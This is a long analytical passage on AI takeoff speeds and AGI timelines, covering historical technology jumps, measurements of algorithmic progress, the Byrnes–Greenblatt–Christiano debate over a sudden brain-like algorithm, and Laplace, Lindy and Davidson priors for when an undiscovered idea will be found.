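Nuclear weapons were one of the largest jumps. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power, which AI Impacts counts as roughly 7,000 years of progress. Grace lists several possible reasons for the jump: fission was a new source of energy, governments spent a vast amount on it soon after physicists understood that a bomb was possible, and a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material. However, the first bombs may not have produced explosions more cheaply than conventional explosives did.

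High-temperature superconductors are a closer parallel to a core algorithm, because a small group discovered them using a simple recipe. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance below a critical temperature. The highest known critical temperature had risen by about 0.41 kelvin a year since 1911, and physicists understood the accepted theory to rule out anything much above 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that reached about that limit, a jump equal to 26 years of progress at the earlier rate. The next year, a related ceramic worked above 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress, and the record then rose more than ten times as fast as it had before. The first discovery surprised mainly theorists, and the larger jump came from searching among related materials.

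The two AI records in the collection show no similar jump. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, changed the whole field by starting the deep learning boom, but its improvement was equal to less than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The winning error rate had fallen from about 28% to 26% the year before, and AlexNet cut it to about 16%, roughly four years of progress in one. There is too little earlier data to measure this trend well. Chess is better documented, and the rating of the best program on one long-running list never jumped by more than ten years of progress between 1984 and 2018.

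Two of the ten events followed a pattern that would also fit Byrnes's scenario. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they could not set the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When one did in 1919, it crossed about four times as fast as the best liners. Intercontinental missiles caused a similar jump in the speed of delivering weapons in 1957. Grace points out that someone who followed the progress of rockets could have predicted that jump. A learning method could likewise improve for years on small problems without raising the best AI performance until it overtakes LLMs.

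### The "one algorithm" argument

AI Impacts also considered the argument that intelligence is a special case. If a technology is simple, people may discover it in very few steps, perhaps one. If it is also extremely valuable, each step should bring enormous progress.

AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things, and large jumps are still rare. Even if simple inventions cause jumps more often than complicated ones, the chance for any particular invention remains low. For example, if simplicity made a large jump ten times as likely, the 1.4% figure would rise only to 14%. AI Impacts called the argument weak, but said it would find it compelling if there were strong reasons to think that intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

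The ten events offer little such evidence. All but the superconductor were large construction or engineering projects, such as the first great pyramid, the George Washington Bridge and the two Atlantic cables. However, AI Impacts looked for jumps in familiar measures and did not sort inventions by simplicity. The collection is therefore a poor test of whether simple ideas cause jumps, though it does put the burden of proof on anyone who expects one.

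### Measuring progress in algorithms

Researchers can also study how past improvements in AI methods affected performance, usually by measuring how much less computing power a new method needs to match an old one. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the term "algorithmic progress" is slightly misleading because part of the gain comes from better data.

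The eight-month halving time implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the inventions behind this gain and could not find enough to account for it. They removed improvements one at a time from a small modern Transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the switch to the Transformer itself, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an older design called the LSTM, but the actual improvement at that scale was only 7.9-fold.

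They found most of what was missing when they trained models of different sizes. Suppose an old method needs compute *C* to reach some level of performance, and a new one needs only *C*/*f*(*C*). Researchers had usually treated *f* as a fixed number. But if the old method's error falls as *C*⁻ᵃ and the new one's as *C*⁻ᵇ, then

*f*(*C*) ∝ *C*^(1 − *a*/*b*)

which stays constant only if *a* and *b* are equal. For the Transformer and the LSTM they are not equal, so the advantage grows with scale.

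| Comparison with the LSTM | Transformer's advantage in compute |
|---|---|
| Small models, easier target | 7.9× |
| Small models, harder target | 29× |
| Estimate for 2017 computing budgets | 77× |
| Estimate for 2023 computing budgets | 352× |

Correcting how developers divided compute between a bigger model and more data brought a further 3.7-fold gain, and this correction also matters more at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the progress they could account for, on a logarithmic scale, to these two changes. The progress they could account for totals 3,360-fold, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

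On this account, much of what looked like a series of inventions was one invention whose benefit grew as companies bought more chips. The efficiency of Transformers relative to the LSTM rises by about 63% a year simply because training budgets grow about fourfold a year, while the efficiency of the same models relative to an ordinary Transformer doesn't rise. The estimates for large budgets are extrapolations from models with at most 29 million weights, and nobody has tuned LSTMs as carefully as Transformers, so the true gap between the two could be smaller. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, is another example of this effect. Its final training run used less than a tenth as many chip-hours as a comparable model from Meta, and Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that its most valuable innovations work best at scale.

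Byrnes drew on this research for *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He thinks that, apart from the Transformer, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have probably made training less than ten times more efficient, or about 30% a year. He checked this against Karpathy's *nanochat*, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, and Karpathy spent $73 training *nanochat*. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could come from cheaper hardware (6×), better learning algorithms (5×), software tuned to the chips (2.5×) and better data (8×).

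Byrnes describes himself as far from an expert on training LLMs, and several readers disputed his figures. One listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. Another objected that his efficiency figure leaves out reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which lets a smaller model do what a larger one could not. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a far higher rate for recent years, estimating that the compute needed to match an existing model fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. But a commenter on LessWrong pointed out that this result depends on a few models whose developers had used far more compute than necessary.

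### The Transformer as a test case

The Transformer is the best recent example of a simple idea that greatly changed AI. In 2017 it scored about 28 on a standard English-to-German translation test, a modest two points above earlier systems, and it took less computation to train. Specialists noticed the improvement, but ordinary users of translation software would hardly have seen it as a leap.

The 77-fold gain in compute had only a small effect because error falls slowly as compute grows. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the part of the Transformer's error that training can remove fell roughly as *C*^(−0.093), where *C* is compute, so a 77-fold increase reduces it by only about a third.

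OpenAI trained its first GPT model on the transformer design in 2018, GPT-3 followed in 2020, and ChatGPT reached the public in late 2022. The larger of the original transformer translation models took about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations to train. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵, a million times as many. Companies had to raise the money, build the data centres and learn how to run them before anyone could see what the design could do.

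Whether the Transformer counts as a discontinuity depends on which past trend it is compared with. If efficiency normally improves almost threefold a year, as Ho and colleagues found, a 77-fold gain is about four years of progress. At Byrnes's rate of 30% a year, it is nearly 17 years, though that comparison is only rough because his rate describes the years after the Transformer.

### Byrnes's case for a jump

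In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects the next paradigm to be an obscure subfield with a few enthusiasts until it first does something that makes people take it seriously as a path to AGI. He estimates that getting from that point to superintelligence will take 0–30 person-years of research, which might take anywhere from no time at all to two years. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which LLMs lead to superintelligence, AI systems and people do the equivalent of millions of person-years of research to make the same progress.

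His argument has four steps:

1. **Most of the work comes early.** LLMs became useful quickly because they imitate human text. A brain-like learner would have to work its way up from nothing, so whatever could stop it from becoming superintelligent would probably also stop it from using language or doing anything else impressive.
2. **Human level is not a natural stopping point.** Once the method works, developers can make the system larger and faster, copy it, and let the copies share what they learn.
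3. **Training is cheap.** One gaming graphics card might be enough, though he expects researchers to use perhaps ten data-centre chips for a couple of weeks. Ten such chips would perform roughly 5 × 10²¹ operations in that time, about a four-thousandth of what GPT-4 needed.
4. **Nothing would hold it back.** For progress to be gradual, some obstacle would have to let the method do impressive things but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. He cannot think of one.

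The Transformer's history does not directly contradict him, because its slow rise depended on enormous amounts of text and compute, and he expects the next method to need little of either. But critics have raised serious objections to each step of his argument.

### Whether early versions would be useful

Christiano disputes the first step. In a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*, he argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will be able to build a slightly worse one. A slightly worse version of something so valuable should also be valuable, so companies will develop and sell it, and the world will change before the best version exists. According to Astral Codex Ten, the post made him the main defender of gradual progress after the economist Robin Hanson. Christiano still expects fast change, with the world economy doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles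 within a single year. At recent growth rates, a doubling takes more than twenty years. He has put the probability of the faster alternative at about 30%.

Yudkowsky answered that a slightly worse design can give a vastly worse result. Suppose each fission in a nuclear reactor causes *k* further fissions on average. If *k* = 0.999, a single fission leads to about 1/(1 − *k*) = 1,000 in all, and then the reaction dies out. If *k* = 1.001, the reaction keeps growing until something stops it. A reactor with almost all of its parts may therefore produce almost no power. An algorithm whose parts only work together could have a similar threshold, but nobody has shown that general intelligence does.

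In Byrnes's scenario, LLMs create a different kind of threshold, because a new method attracts little money or attention until it can do something that LLMs can't, and LLMs can do a lot. Its early versions might improve steadily, as aeroplanes did before they could cross the Atlantic, without anyone outside the field noticing.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied, in the comments on Byrnes's essay, that developers would not have to choose between the two. They could combine an early version of the new method with an LLM, and the combination would be useful before the new method was useful on its own. The original AlphaGo, for example, learned from human games before it improved by playing against itself. The new method would then contribute to AI progress gradually, though it might speed that progress up.

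Byrnes doubts that imitation would help a brain-like learner. When Alice doesn't understand something Bob says, she asks what he means, whereas an LLM in training learns to say the same thing in the same situation. He thinks a module that made Alice repeat Bob's words would hinder her understanding. Greenblatt answered that the method doesn't need to imitate people in exactly the way an LLM does, as long as developers can find some way to use human data.

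Greenblatt's argument is more convincing, because developers have strong reasons to try combinations and have already succeeded with some, such as SOAR's mixture of an LLM and program search. But a mixture isn't guaranteed to work. Another commenter compared the task to copying a steam engine one piece at a time. Each stage of the engine's invention was useful, but a copy may do nothing until the last piece is in place. Researchers copying the brain could face the same problem, even though evolution built it in useful steps.

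### From human level to superhuman

Byrnes supports his second step with the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go purely by playing against itself. He says that reaching the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but going far beyond it took very little more.

Greenblatt looked at AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, its rating rose from about that of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above that of the best. The human range looks narrow in that run, but the final version, which used a larger network, took more compute to reach the same ratings, and Go and chess programs in general spent many years between amateur and champion level. Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much compute.

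These observations are compatible because Byrnes is mainly talking about research effort and Greenblatt about compute. If the chips are available, a 300-fold increase in compute could happen within months. The comparison with Go is also weaker because a Go program can get as much clear feedback as it needs by playing itself, which a system that has to run a company or choose scientific projects can't do.

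### Who would get there first

The third step, cheap training, need not cause a sudden jump in capability, because developers usually get something to work inefficiently before they make it cheap. For example, Karpathy's far cheaper equivalent of GPT-2 came seven years after the original. Greenblatt expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with a much larger cluster will train a system that automates big parts of AI research.

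By Byrnes's figures, a first working version a thousand times less efficient than the one he imagines would need about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, a quarter of the computation used to train GPT-4. Several companies could easily afford that but a hobbyist could not, so the first convincing demonstration would probably come from a well-funded group, if such a group tried the idea. In 2025 Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 data-centre chips would go from unimpressive results to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group had built powerful AI.

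### What could slow it down

The fourth step is the most important, because the first three can all be true and progress can still be slow if the method needs something that takes years to supply. Christiano's general answer is that developers would already be using advantages such as size, speed and copying before the system reached human level, to make up for whatever it did badly. Byrnes replies that this cannot be true of every ingredient, since one of them has to be the slowest.

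Greenblatt suggests that inefficiency could prevent a sudden jump. Early versions might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain to match the best experts, and researchers would need a long time to close that gap. Another commenter suggested that the brain might rely on perhaps twenty separate innovations. An AI built with only a few of them might be very expensive or no better than an unskilled worker, and each of the others could be hard to find. Byrnes thinks that once researchers understood the outline, they would quickly find the details in the hundred thousand or so papers on how the brain works. That is optimistic, because neuroscientists still disagree about what many of those details do.

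Byrnes wrote his post on LLM progress partly to settle this question. Some people think researchers who take up a new machine-learning method soon get close to the best it can do with the available chips and data. Others think there are always many improvements left to find, which take thousands of person-years and together make an enormous difference. If improvements to the learning algorithm since the Transformer have added up to less than a factor of ten, as Byrnes estimates, the first view looks better. Oddly, Byrnes associates that view with Christiano, who guessed in 2018 that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the computers, data and other software of 2017, could nearly match that year's AI within about three years.

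The belief that researchers quickly exhaust a method can support either side. If it is true, progress along existing lines holds few surprises, but a really new method could reach its full strength soon after its discovery. Byrnes admits that the analogy with LLMs is not strong evidence, and a factor of ten is still a lot if it decides whether a system can do a job. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* similarly says that the findings on scale could support either side of the debate over whether AI could rapidly improve its own software. It treats them as weak evidence against predicting future algorithmic progress from the past.

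### Hanson's view that content matters more

In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that a mind's power comes mostly from its accumulated knowledge and skills, which are slow to acquire, and much less from its architecture. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky as expecting ability to rise over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Hanson thought that innovations usually come in many small pieces from many people. In a passage from his book *The Age of Em*, reprinted in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016), he describes the scenario he doubts, in which a small team with tiny resources finds one big innovation in software architecture and applies it to its system.

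The record since then partly supports both men. Developers spend heavily on data, and in Byrnes's breakdown of the *nanochat* saving, better data contributed more than better learning algorithms. But replacing the LSTM, a change of architecture, contributed far more than any other single change in Gundlach and colleagues' accounting. It also made the content much easier to acquire. Nobody had to write down an LLM's knowledge of chemistry, because the same program learned it from text.

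Because that text would already be available to a new learning algorithm, Byrnes doesn't think having to acquire accumulated knowledge would slow it down much. He says a superintelligence that knew nothing about cryptocurrency could understand it better than any expert after a day of reading and experimenting. This is plausible for published knowledge, but less so for knowledge that nobody has yet, such as whether a drug is safe, or for skills that factories and laboratories learn by trial and error. Hanson's argument is therefore a good reason to expect delays in what AI achieves in the world, but a weaker reason to expect delays in its ability to learn.

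### An overhang of chips

When the Transformer appeared, developers had to wait for hardware that could reveal its strengths. A new algorithm could use the vast data centres that companies have already built for LLMs. Unused resources that a new idea can exploit at once are called an overhang. The chips in these data centres are already in use, but their owners could switch them to the new algorithm if it worked better.

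AlexNet benefited from a small overhang because its creators could train it on two graphics cards designed for video games. We can roughly estimate the present overhang from GPT-4, whose training used enough compute for 67 human lifetimes at the earlier estimate of 3 × 10²³ operations each. If that training took three months, the same chips could have run about 8,000 brains at human speed. Developers have built much larger clusters since, and Byrnes expects there to be enough chips for hundreds of millions of human-level AIs by the time the new method arrives.

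An overhang matters most for an algorithm whose advantage grows with scale. Suppose a new method is 8 times more efficient than a Transformer in a small experiment, and its lead grows as quickly as the Transformer's lead over the LSTM did, roughly doubling with each tenfold increase in compute. At 100,000 times the compute, it would be about 250 times more efficient. Transformer users needed years to reach such scales, but the owner of a large data centre could now reach them in a few training runs. Gundlach and colleagues add that a method might do worse than existing ones in small tests but better in large ones. Researchers with few chips would reject such a method, and its first success would come as a surprise.

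AI Impacts argues that being able to make many copies of an AI cannot by itself create a jump. Any software is easy to copy, but a new audio player, for example, only replaces a slightly worse one on computers people already have. Copies of a new AI would likewise replace copies of the previous best AI. The overhang can therefore make a jump much bigger only if the new algorithm is already far ahead of what it replaces.

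Some practical problems would also reduce the jump. Engineers would have to adapt the new algorithm to chips and networks that companies bought for Transformers. One commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that a brain-like system would spend most of its time moving signals between distant connections, which graphics chips do much less well than arithmetic. A cautious company would also run a series of medium-sized tests before committing a whole data centre to the algorithm, which would give at least its own staff some weeks or months of warning.

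### A jump compared with what

The better LLMs are when the algorithm is discovered, the smaller the jump in what the best AI can do. An AI that could do the work of an average office employee would be a huge leap if LLMs did not exist, but only a useful addition to models that already finish week-long programming tasks and prove famous theorems. In mathematics, there might be no jump. The jump would be largest where LLMs are weak, such as in learning on the job or judging which research is worth doing.

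Stronger LLMs also make the new method look more sudden, because more time passes before it can do anything they can't. By then, less work may remain before it is superhuman.

Fast progress also distorts AI Impacts' measure. Greenblatt equates two years of recent AI progress with about a 400-fold increase in effective compute, which combines more chips with better algorithms. At that rate, a factor of 20 a year, a new algorithm would have to be 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, times more efficient to count as a ten-year jump. Almost nothing could qualify, yet a jump of only two years might be very important. On METR's trend, the length of tasks AI can do grows tenfold a year, so a two-year jump would take AI from tasks that take a person a week to tasks that take about two years.

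Greenblatt personally estimated in 2025 that there was about a 10% chance of a jump at least that large, from a new paradigm or a sudden algorithmic advance, before AI can fully automate AI research, and about a 20% chance before extremely powerful superintelligence. *Continuity Assumptions* suggests that people's intuitions about smooth and sudden change are deeply held and seldom shift much in response to single examples, which may be why Christiano and Yudkowsky could study the same history and still disagree strongly. Greenblatt's figures fit the evidence better than either extreme. Large jumps are rare, and developers would probably get some early use out of a new method by combining it with LLMs. But a new method would not have to wait for the chips that the Transformer needed, because they are already running.

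## Estimating when an undiscovered idea will be found

An undiscovered idea has no record of progress to extrapolate, so forecasters have used simple rules based on how long people have already tried or how long the present methods have lasted. Because these rules use so little information, their estimates depend heavily on what the forecaster chooses to count.

### Counting failed years

In the 18th century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely before the first day.

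The same reasoning works for something that has never happened. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, applies it to AI by treating each year of research as a trial and AGI as a success. The chance of success after *n* failed years follows in four steps:

1. If each year succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
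2. The average of this over all values of *p* from 0 to 1 is 1/(*n* + 1).
3. In the same way, the average chance of *n* + *m* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1).
4. Someone who has already seen *n* failures should therefore expect *m* more with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). What remains is the chance of at least one success:

P(success within *m* years) = *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

Most accounts date AI research from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. If nobody has built AGI yet, that makes 70 failed years. The chance of success is then 1/72, or about 1.4%, within the next year and 10/81, or about 12%, within the next ten.

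Davidson thinks Laplace's starting assumption is far too optimistic, because it implies a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. The result also depends on how long a trial lasts, and monthly trials would raise the chance for the first ten years to 99%. After 70 years of failure, the length of a trial hardly matters, since monthly trials give 12.5% for the next decade. But the estimate is still too optimistic, because the rule treats the 70 failures as the only reason for doubt. People in 1956 already had another reason, since ambitious research projects rarely succeed within a few years.

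### The age of a paradigm

A closely related rule uses the age of the present state of affairs. It is often called Lindy's law, after a New York delicatessen where comedians talked about how long shows would run. The astrophysicist Richard Gott published a derivation in 1993. Suppose someone comes across a state of affairs at a random moment in its life, when its age is *t*. The fraction of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The state ends within the next *x* years only if that fraction is at least *t*/(*t* + *x*), and the chance of this is

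P(ends within *x* years) = 1 − *t*/(*t* + *x*) = *x* / (*x* + *t*)

Gott had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. The formula gives a 25% chance that the Wall would fall within 2⅔ years and a 75% chance that it would fall within 24 years. It fell 20 years after his visit. Laplace's formula differs only by adding 1 to the denominator, so the two are almost the same for long periods.

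In May 2026, Scott Alexander used the rule in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* against people who say that AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. His answer depends on how big the new paradigm must be. If AGI will use deep learning but not LLMs, as LeCun believes, it needs an advance as big as the Transformer, which was nine years old. If it needs an advance as big as deep learning itself, the relevant age is sixteen years. The chance of finding the advance reaches 25% when *x* is a third of *t*, which is three years for an LLM-sized paradigm and about five for one the size of deep learning. He points out that many people who expect LLMs to become AGI think it will take about that long.

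The estimate depends heavily on which of his landmarks we count from. He gives only a decade, the 1950s, for neural networks, so the table uses 1957, the year Frank Rosenblatt proposed the perceptron, an early neural network.

| Clock starts with | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks (1957) | 69 years | 23 years | 69 years | 13% |
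| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 38% |
| The Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 53% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 years | 16 months | 4 years | 71% |
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 83% |

The rows are forecasts for discoveries of different sizes, so they don't contradict each other. Someone who thinks AI needs one more step like reasoning models should expect it very soon, while someone who thinks it needs an idea as basic as neural networks should expect to wait decades. The rule converts an opinion about the size of the missing idea into a date, but it doesn't help anyone form that opinion.

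Alexander is also too quick to assume that another paradigm as big as the Transformer would lead to AGI. On the view he is answering, the Transformer itself did not, so the next one might not either. If only half of such paradigms would be enough, the 25% chance within three years falls to about 12%.

### Whether the rule sets an upper bound

Alexander considers the objection that the easiest ideas are found first, which would make each paradigm harder to find than the last. He replies that fields also gain researchers, which usually keeps the time between advances about constant. Because AI has grown unusually fast and AI systems will soon contribute to the research, he expects faster progress than the rule predicts and calls the rule "a useful upper bound".

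The rule cannot literally give an upper bound, because the chance of waiting longer than *x* years, *t*/(*x* + *t*), shrinks very slowly as *x* grows. For a nine-year-old paradigm, there is a 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years. Alexander presumably means that the real wait will probably be shorter than the rule suggests, but one wait on his own list was much longer. In 1976, nine years after his date for networks with several layers, the rule would have given even odds of another landmark by 1985. The next landmark on his list, modern deep learning, came 34 years after 1976. The rule gave a 21% chance of a wait that long, so the delay doesn't discredit it as a forecast, but it does show that the rule can be much too optimistic.

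Davidson warns against the general argument that something which has lasted *Y* years will probably last about *Y* more. Nobody would expect a month-old building to stand for only another month, because most buildings last much longer. Similarly, anyone with independent reasons to think that major paradigms are hard to find should expect a longer wait than this rule implies.

Another of Alexander's arguments weakens the claim. He thinks AI companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms as long as LLMs keep improving with scale. If so, most of the growth in AI research adds little to the search for alternatives. If scaling stalled, he expects a few months of confusion while companies tried out existing proposals. This is plausible if the right idea is among those proposals, but otherwise the companies would have to wait for somebody to think of it.

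### Davidson's model

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but replaces its fixed assumptions with four inputs:

- The start date determines which failures count. He mostly uses 1956.
- A trial can be a calendar year, or a given increase in research or computing power.
- The first-trial probability, 1/*N*, is the chance that someone would have given the first trial before seeing any failures.
- The number of virtual successes, *v*, controls how much each failure lowers the estimate. Failures count for more when *v* is small.

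After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*). If *v* is 1, the chance of success within the next *m* trials is *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1). This is Laplace's rule when *N* is 2.

The first-trial probability matters most, and Davidson estimates it from four reference classes. He lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields achieved, which took a median of 75 years. After allowing for the failures that such a list omits, he gets a conservative estimate of 1/300 per year. Mathematicians have about a 1/170 chance per year of resolving a given notable conjecture. Technologies that transform work and society have been so rare that the annual probability for AGI should be below 1/130. It should also be below about 1/100, because applying a higher probability to every transformative technology that people are now trying to build would predict too many successes.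 Davidson calls all these arguments weak and settles on 1/300, with a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

With yearly trials from 1956 to 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 is then 16/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1), or 4.2%. The other kinds of trial give higher figures:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% increase in all AI research to date | 2% | 8% | 15% |
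| A 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson combines these, gives a 10% weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible, and arrives at an 8% probability of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His range for 2036 is 1% to 18%. He also calculated that the 8% should fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025.

Under this model, researchers' long record of failure does not by itself justify thinking that AGI is extremely unlikely soon. With *N* at 300, the 70 years of failure since 1956 lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370. Anyone whose estimate is far below that must have other grounds for thinking that AGI takes many centuries.

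The model also provides a check on Alexander's figures. Davidson considers values of *v* from 0.5 to 1 reasonable. Over long periods, the Lindy formula generalizes to 1 − (*t*/(*t* + *x*))^*v*. With *v* at 0.5, an LLM-sized paradigm has a 25% chance of arriving within seven years rather than three.

Davidson deliberately excludes most of the evidence about AI progress. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and each year learned only how much research and compute had gone into AI and whether AGI existed. That person would know nothing about what LLMs can do. In 2021 Davidson thought the state of AI was a reason to lower his estimate of the probability of AGI in the next few years, but a forecaster who now looks at AI's results in mathematics and programming would probably raise it.

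Compute has also grown faster than he assumed. His central forecast implied that the largest training run would grow about 22,000-fold between 2020 and 2036. By 2023, GPT-4 had used nearly 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, which is more than 40% of that growth on the logarithmic scale he uses for trials. His figures are for AGI by any route, so they include the chance that scaling succeeds and nobody finds a hidden algorithm.

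Open Philanthropy published the report with three academic reviews, all critical in some way. In *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), Hanson complained that key assumptions were scattered through the text and hard to find. His main objection was that such a simple model is more trustworthy about the middle of a distribution than about its early part, which is where the headline result of 8% by 2036 falls. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser thought the precision of the answer hid how vague the question and inputs were, and recommended a wider range. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern found the estimate as reasonable as any other single number, but did not think a single number could represent this kind of ignorance. He also pointed out that if AGI needs three breakthroughs in a row, forecasters would have to recalculate the inputs after each one.

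### Years of research and numbers of researchers

Years are a poor measure of effort when the number of researchers keeps changing. If AI research grows by about 7% a year, the next ten years will contain as much of it as all the years since 1956. If each researcher's year of work counts as one trial, Laplace's rule then gives a chance of *n*/(2*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of past trials. That is about half, instead of 12%. Davidson prefers a growth rate of 11%, based on the number of peer-reviewed AI papers. At that rate, the next decade would contain 1.8 times as much research as all earlier years, and the chance would be about 65%.

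Davidson rejects this way of counting because it assumes that a researcher today is as likely to make the discovery as one of the few who worked on AI in 1956. In the 20th century the number of researchers grew exponentially while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly constant, which suggests that later discoveries take more work. He therefore measures trials by percentage increases in all research to date, so every year contains the same number of trials if research grows by a constant percentage each year. AI research has grown by 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole, so a year of AI research counts for about two and a half ordinary years. This still doubles his estimate from 4% to 8%.

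A reader's comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* makes a similar change to Gott's argument, which assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment. If the number of people who wonder when AI will arrive grows exponentially, most of them live near the end of the wait, and the typical one lives only one doubling time before AI arrives. The weakness of this argument is that interest can grow even when AI is not near. Many more people were asking about AI in the mid-1980s than ten years earlier, and that boom ended without AGI.

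For a hidden core algorithm, the relevant researchers are those who work on new kinds of learning. *Foom & Doom 1* describes them as people "playing with toy models" and publishing their results online. If their number has grown as quickly as the AI industry, the chance of finding the algorithm within ten years could be close to half. If it has stayed about the same, calendar years are the better measure and Laplace's estimate of 12% still applies. Nobody has good figures for the size of this group.

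### Counting the missing insights

Some forecasters try to count the discoveries that remain. The Median Group, a small research organisation, published a model of this kind in 2018 and later revised it. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* quotes the model's central assumption, that AI progresses by accumulating insights. The group defines insights as fundamental advances in understanding that improve what AI can do without using more resources, which separates them from growth in computing power.

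The last four landmarks on Alexander's list, from deep learning to reasoning models, came about five years apart on average. To illustrate how such a model behaves, we can assume that insights keep arriving at that rate, at random times, and that each supplies one of the missing pieces.

| Missing insights | Chance of finding all within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 98% |
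| 2 | 59% | 91% |
| 6 | 2% | 21% |

Hassabis's guess of one or two missing breakthroughs leads to a very different ten-year forecast from Carmack's guess of half a dozen, even though the guesses sound fairly close. The forecasts also depend on the assumption that every new insight is useful. If only half are, the chance of finding a single missing insight within ten years falls to 63%, and the chance of finding two falls to 26%.

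It is hard to say what counts as one insight. A forum post, *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, lists six problems that research must solve first: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. A better way of generalising might also improve data efficiency and reliability, so that fewer than six ideas would be needed, but continual learning might need several. The post also says that LLMs have made no progress on any of the six, which is hard to reconcile with how quickly they now learn unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3.

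Someone who has no idea how many insights are missing can apply the Lindy rule to insights instead of years. If the field has found 20 important ones since 1956 and will find five more in the next decade, the chance that those five complete the set is 5/25, or 20%. Davidson also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In these models, the chance of success starts very low, rises to a peak and slowly declines. After a few decades, their estimates are within a factor of two of his simpler model's, because he assumed nothing about how many steps remain, and there might be only one. Counting insights therefore improves a forecast only if the forecaster has evidence about how many are still missing.

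### AI systems that search for learning algorithms

All these estimates assume that people do the searching, but computers have also searched for learning algorithms. In 2020, researchers at Google built AutoML-Zero, which began with empty programs and changed them at random, using only basic mathematical operations. It kept the programs that learned best on small image-recognition tasks. Over many generations, the system reinvented a simple neural network trained by gradient descent, an algorithm that was already decades old. This shows that random changes can produce a learning algorithm if partial versions already work a little.

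In 2023, a similar search found a new algorithm called Lion, a short rule for adjusting a network's weights during training. Lion keeps a running average of recent adjustments and uses only its direction, so every weight moves by the same amount. It is simpler than Adam, the standard method, and needs less memory. Lion reduced the compute needed for one large image task by up to a factor of five, but its advantage for language models was much smaller.

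In October 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more ambitious result in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*. Normally people decide what a reinforcement-learning agent should predict, such as its future reward, and how it should correct its predictions. Oh and colleagues left both to the computer:

1. Many agents play different games. Besides choosing actions, each agent makes predictions to which nobody has given a meaning.
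2. A second network looks at what an agent did, predicted and received, and produces targets for it.
3. The agent adjusts its weights to bring its actions and predictions closer to those targets.
4. The program adjusts the second network so that agents which follow its targets collect more reward.

The second network thus becomes the learning rule. After training on 57 Atari games, the rule outperformed the best hand-designed rules on those games and worked well on games outside its training set. Some of the predictions anticipated important events, such as large rewards, that ordinary methods captured less well. Finding the rule took only about as much experience as three ordinary experiments on the 57 games.

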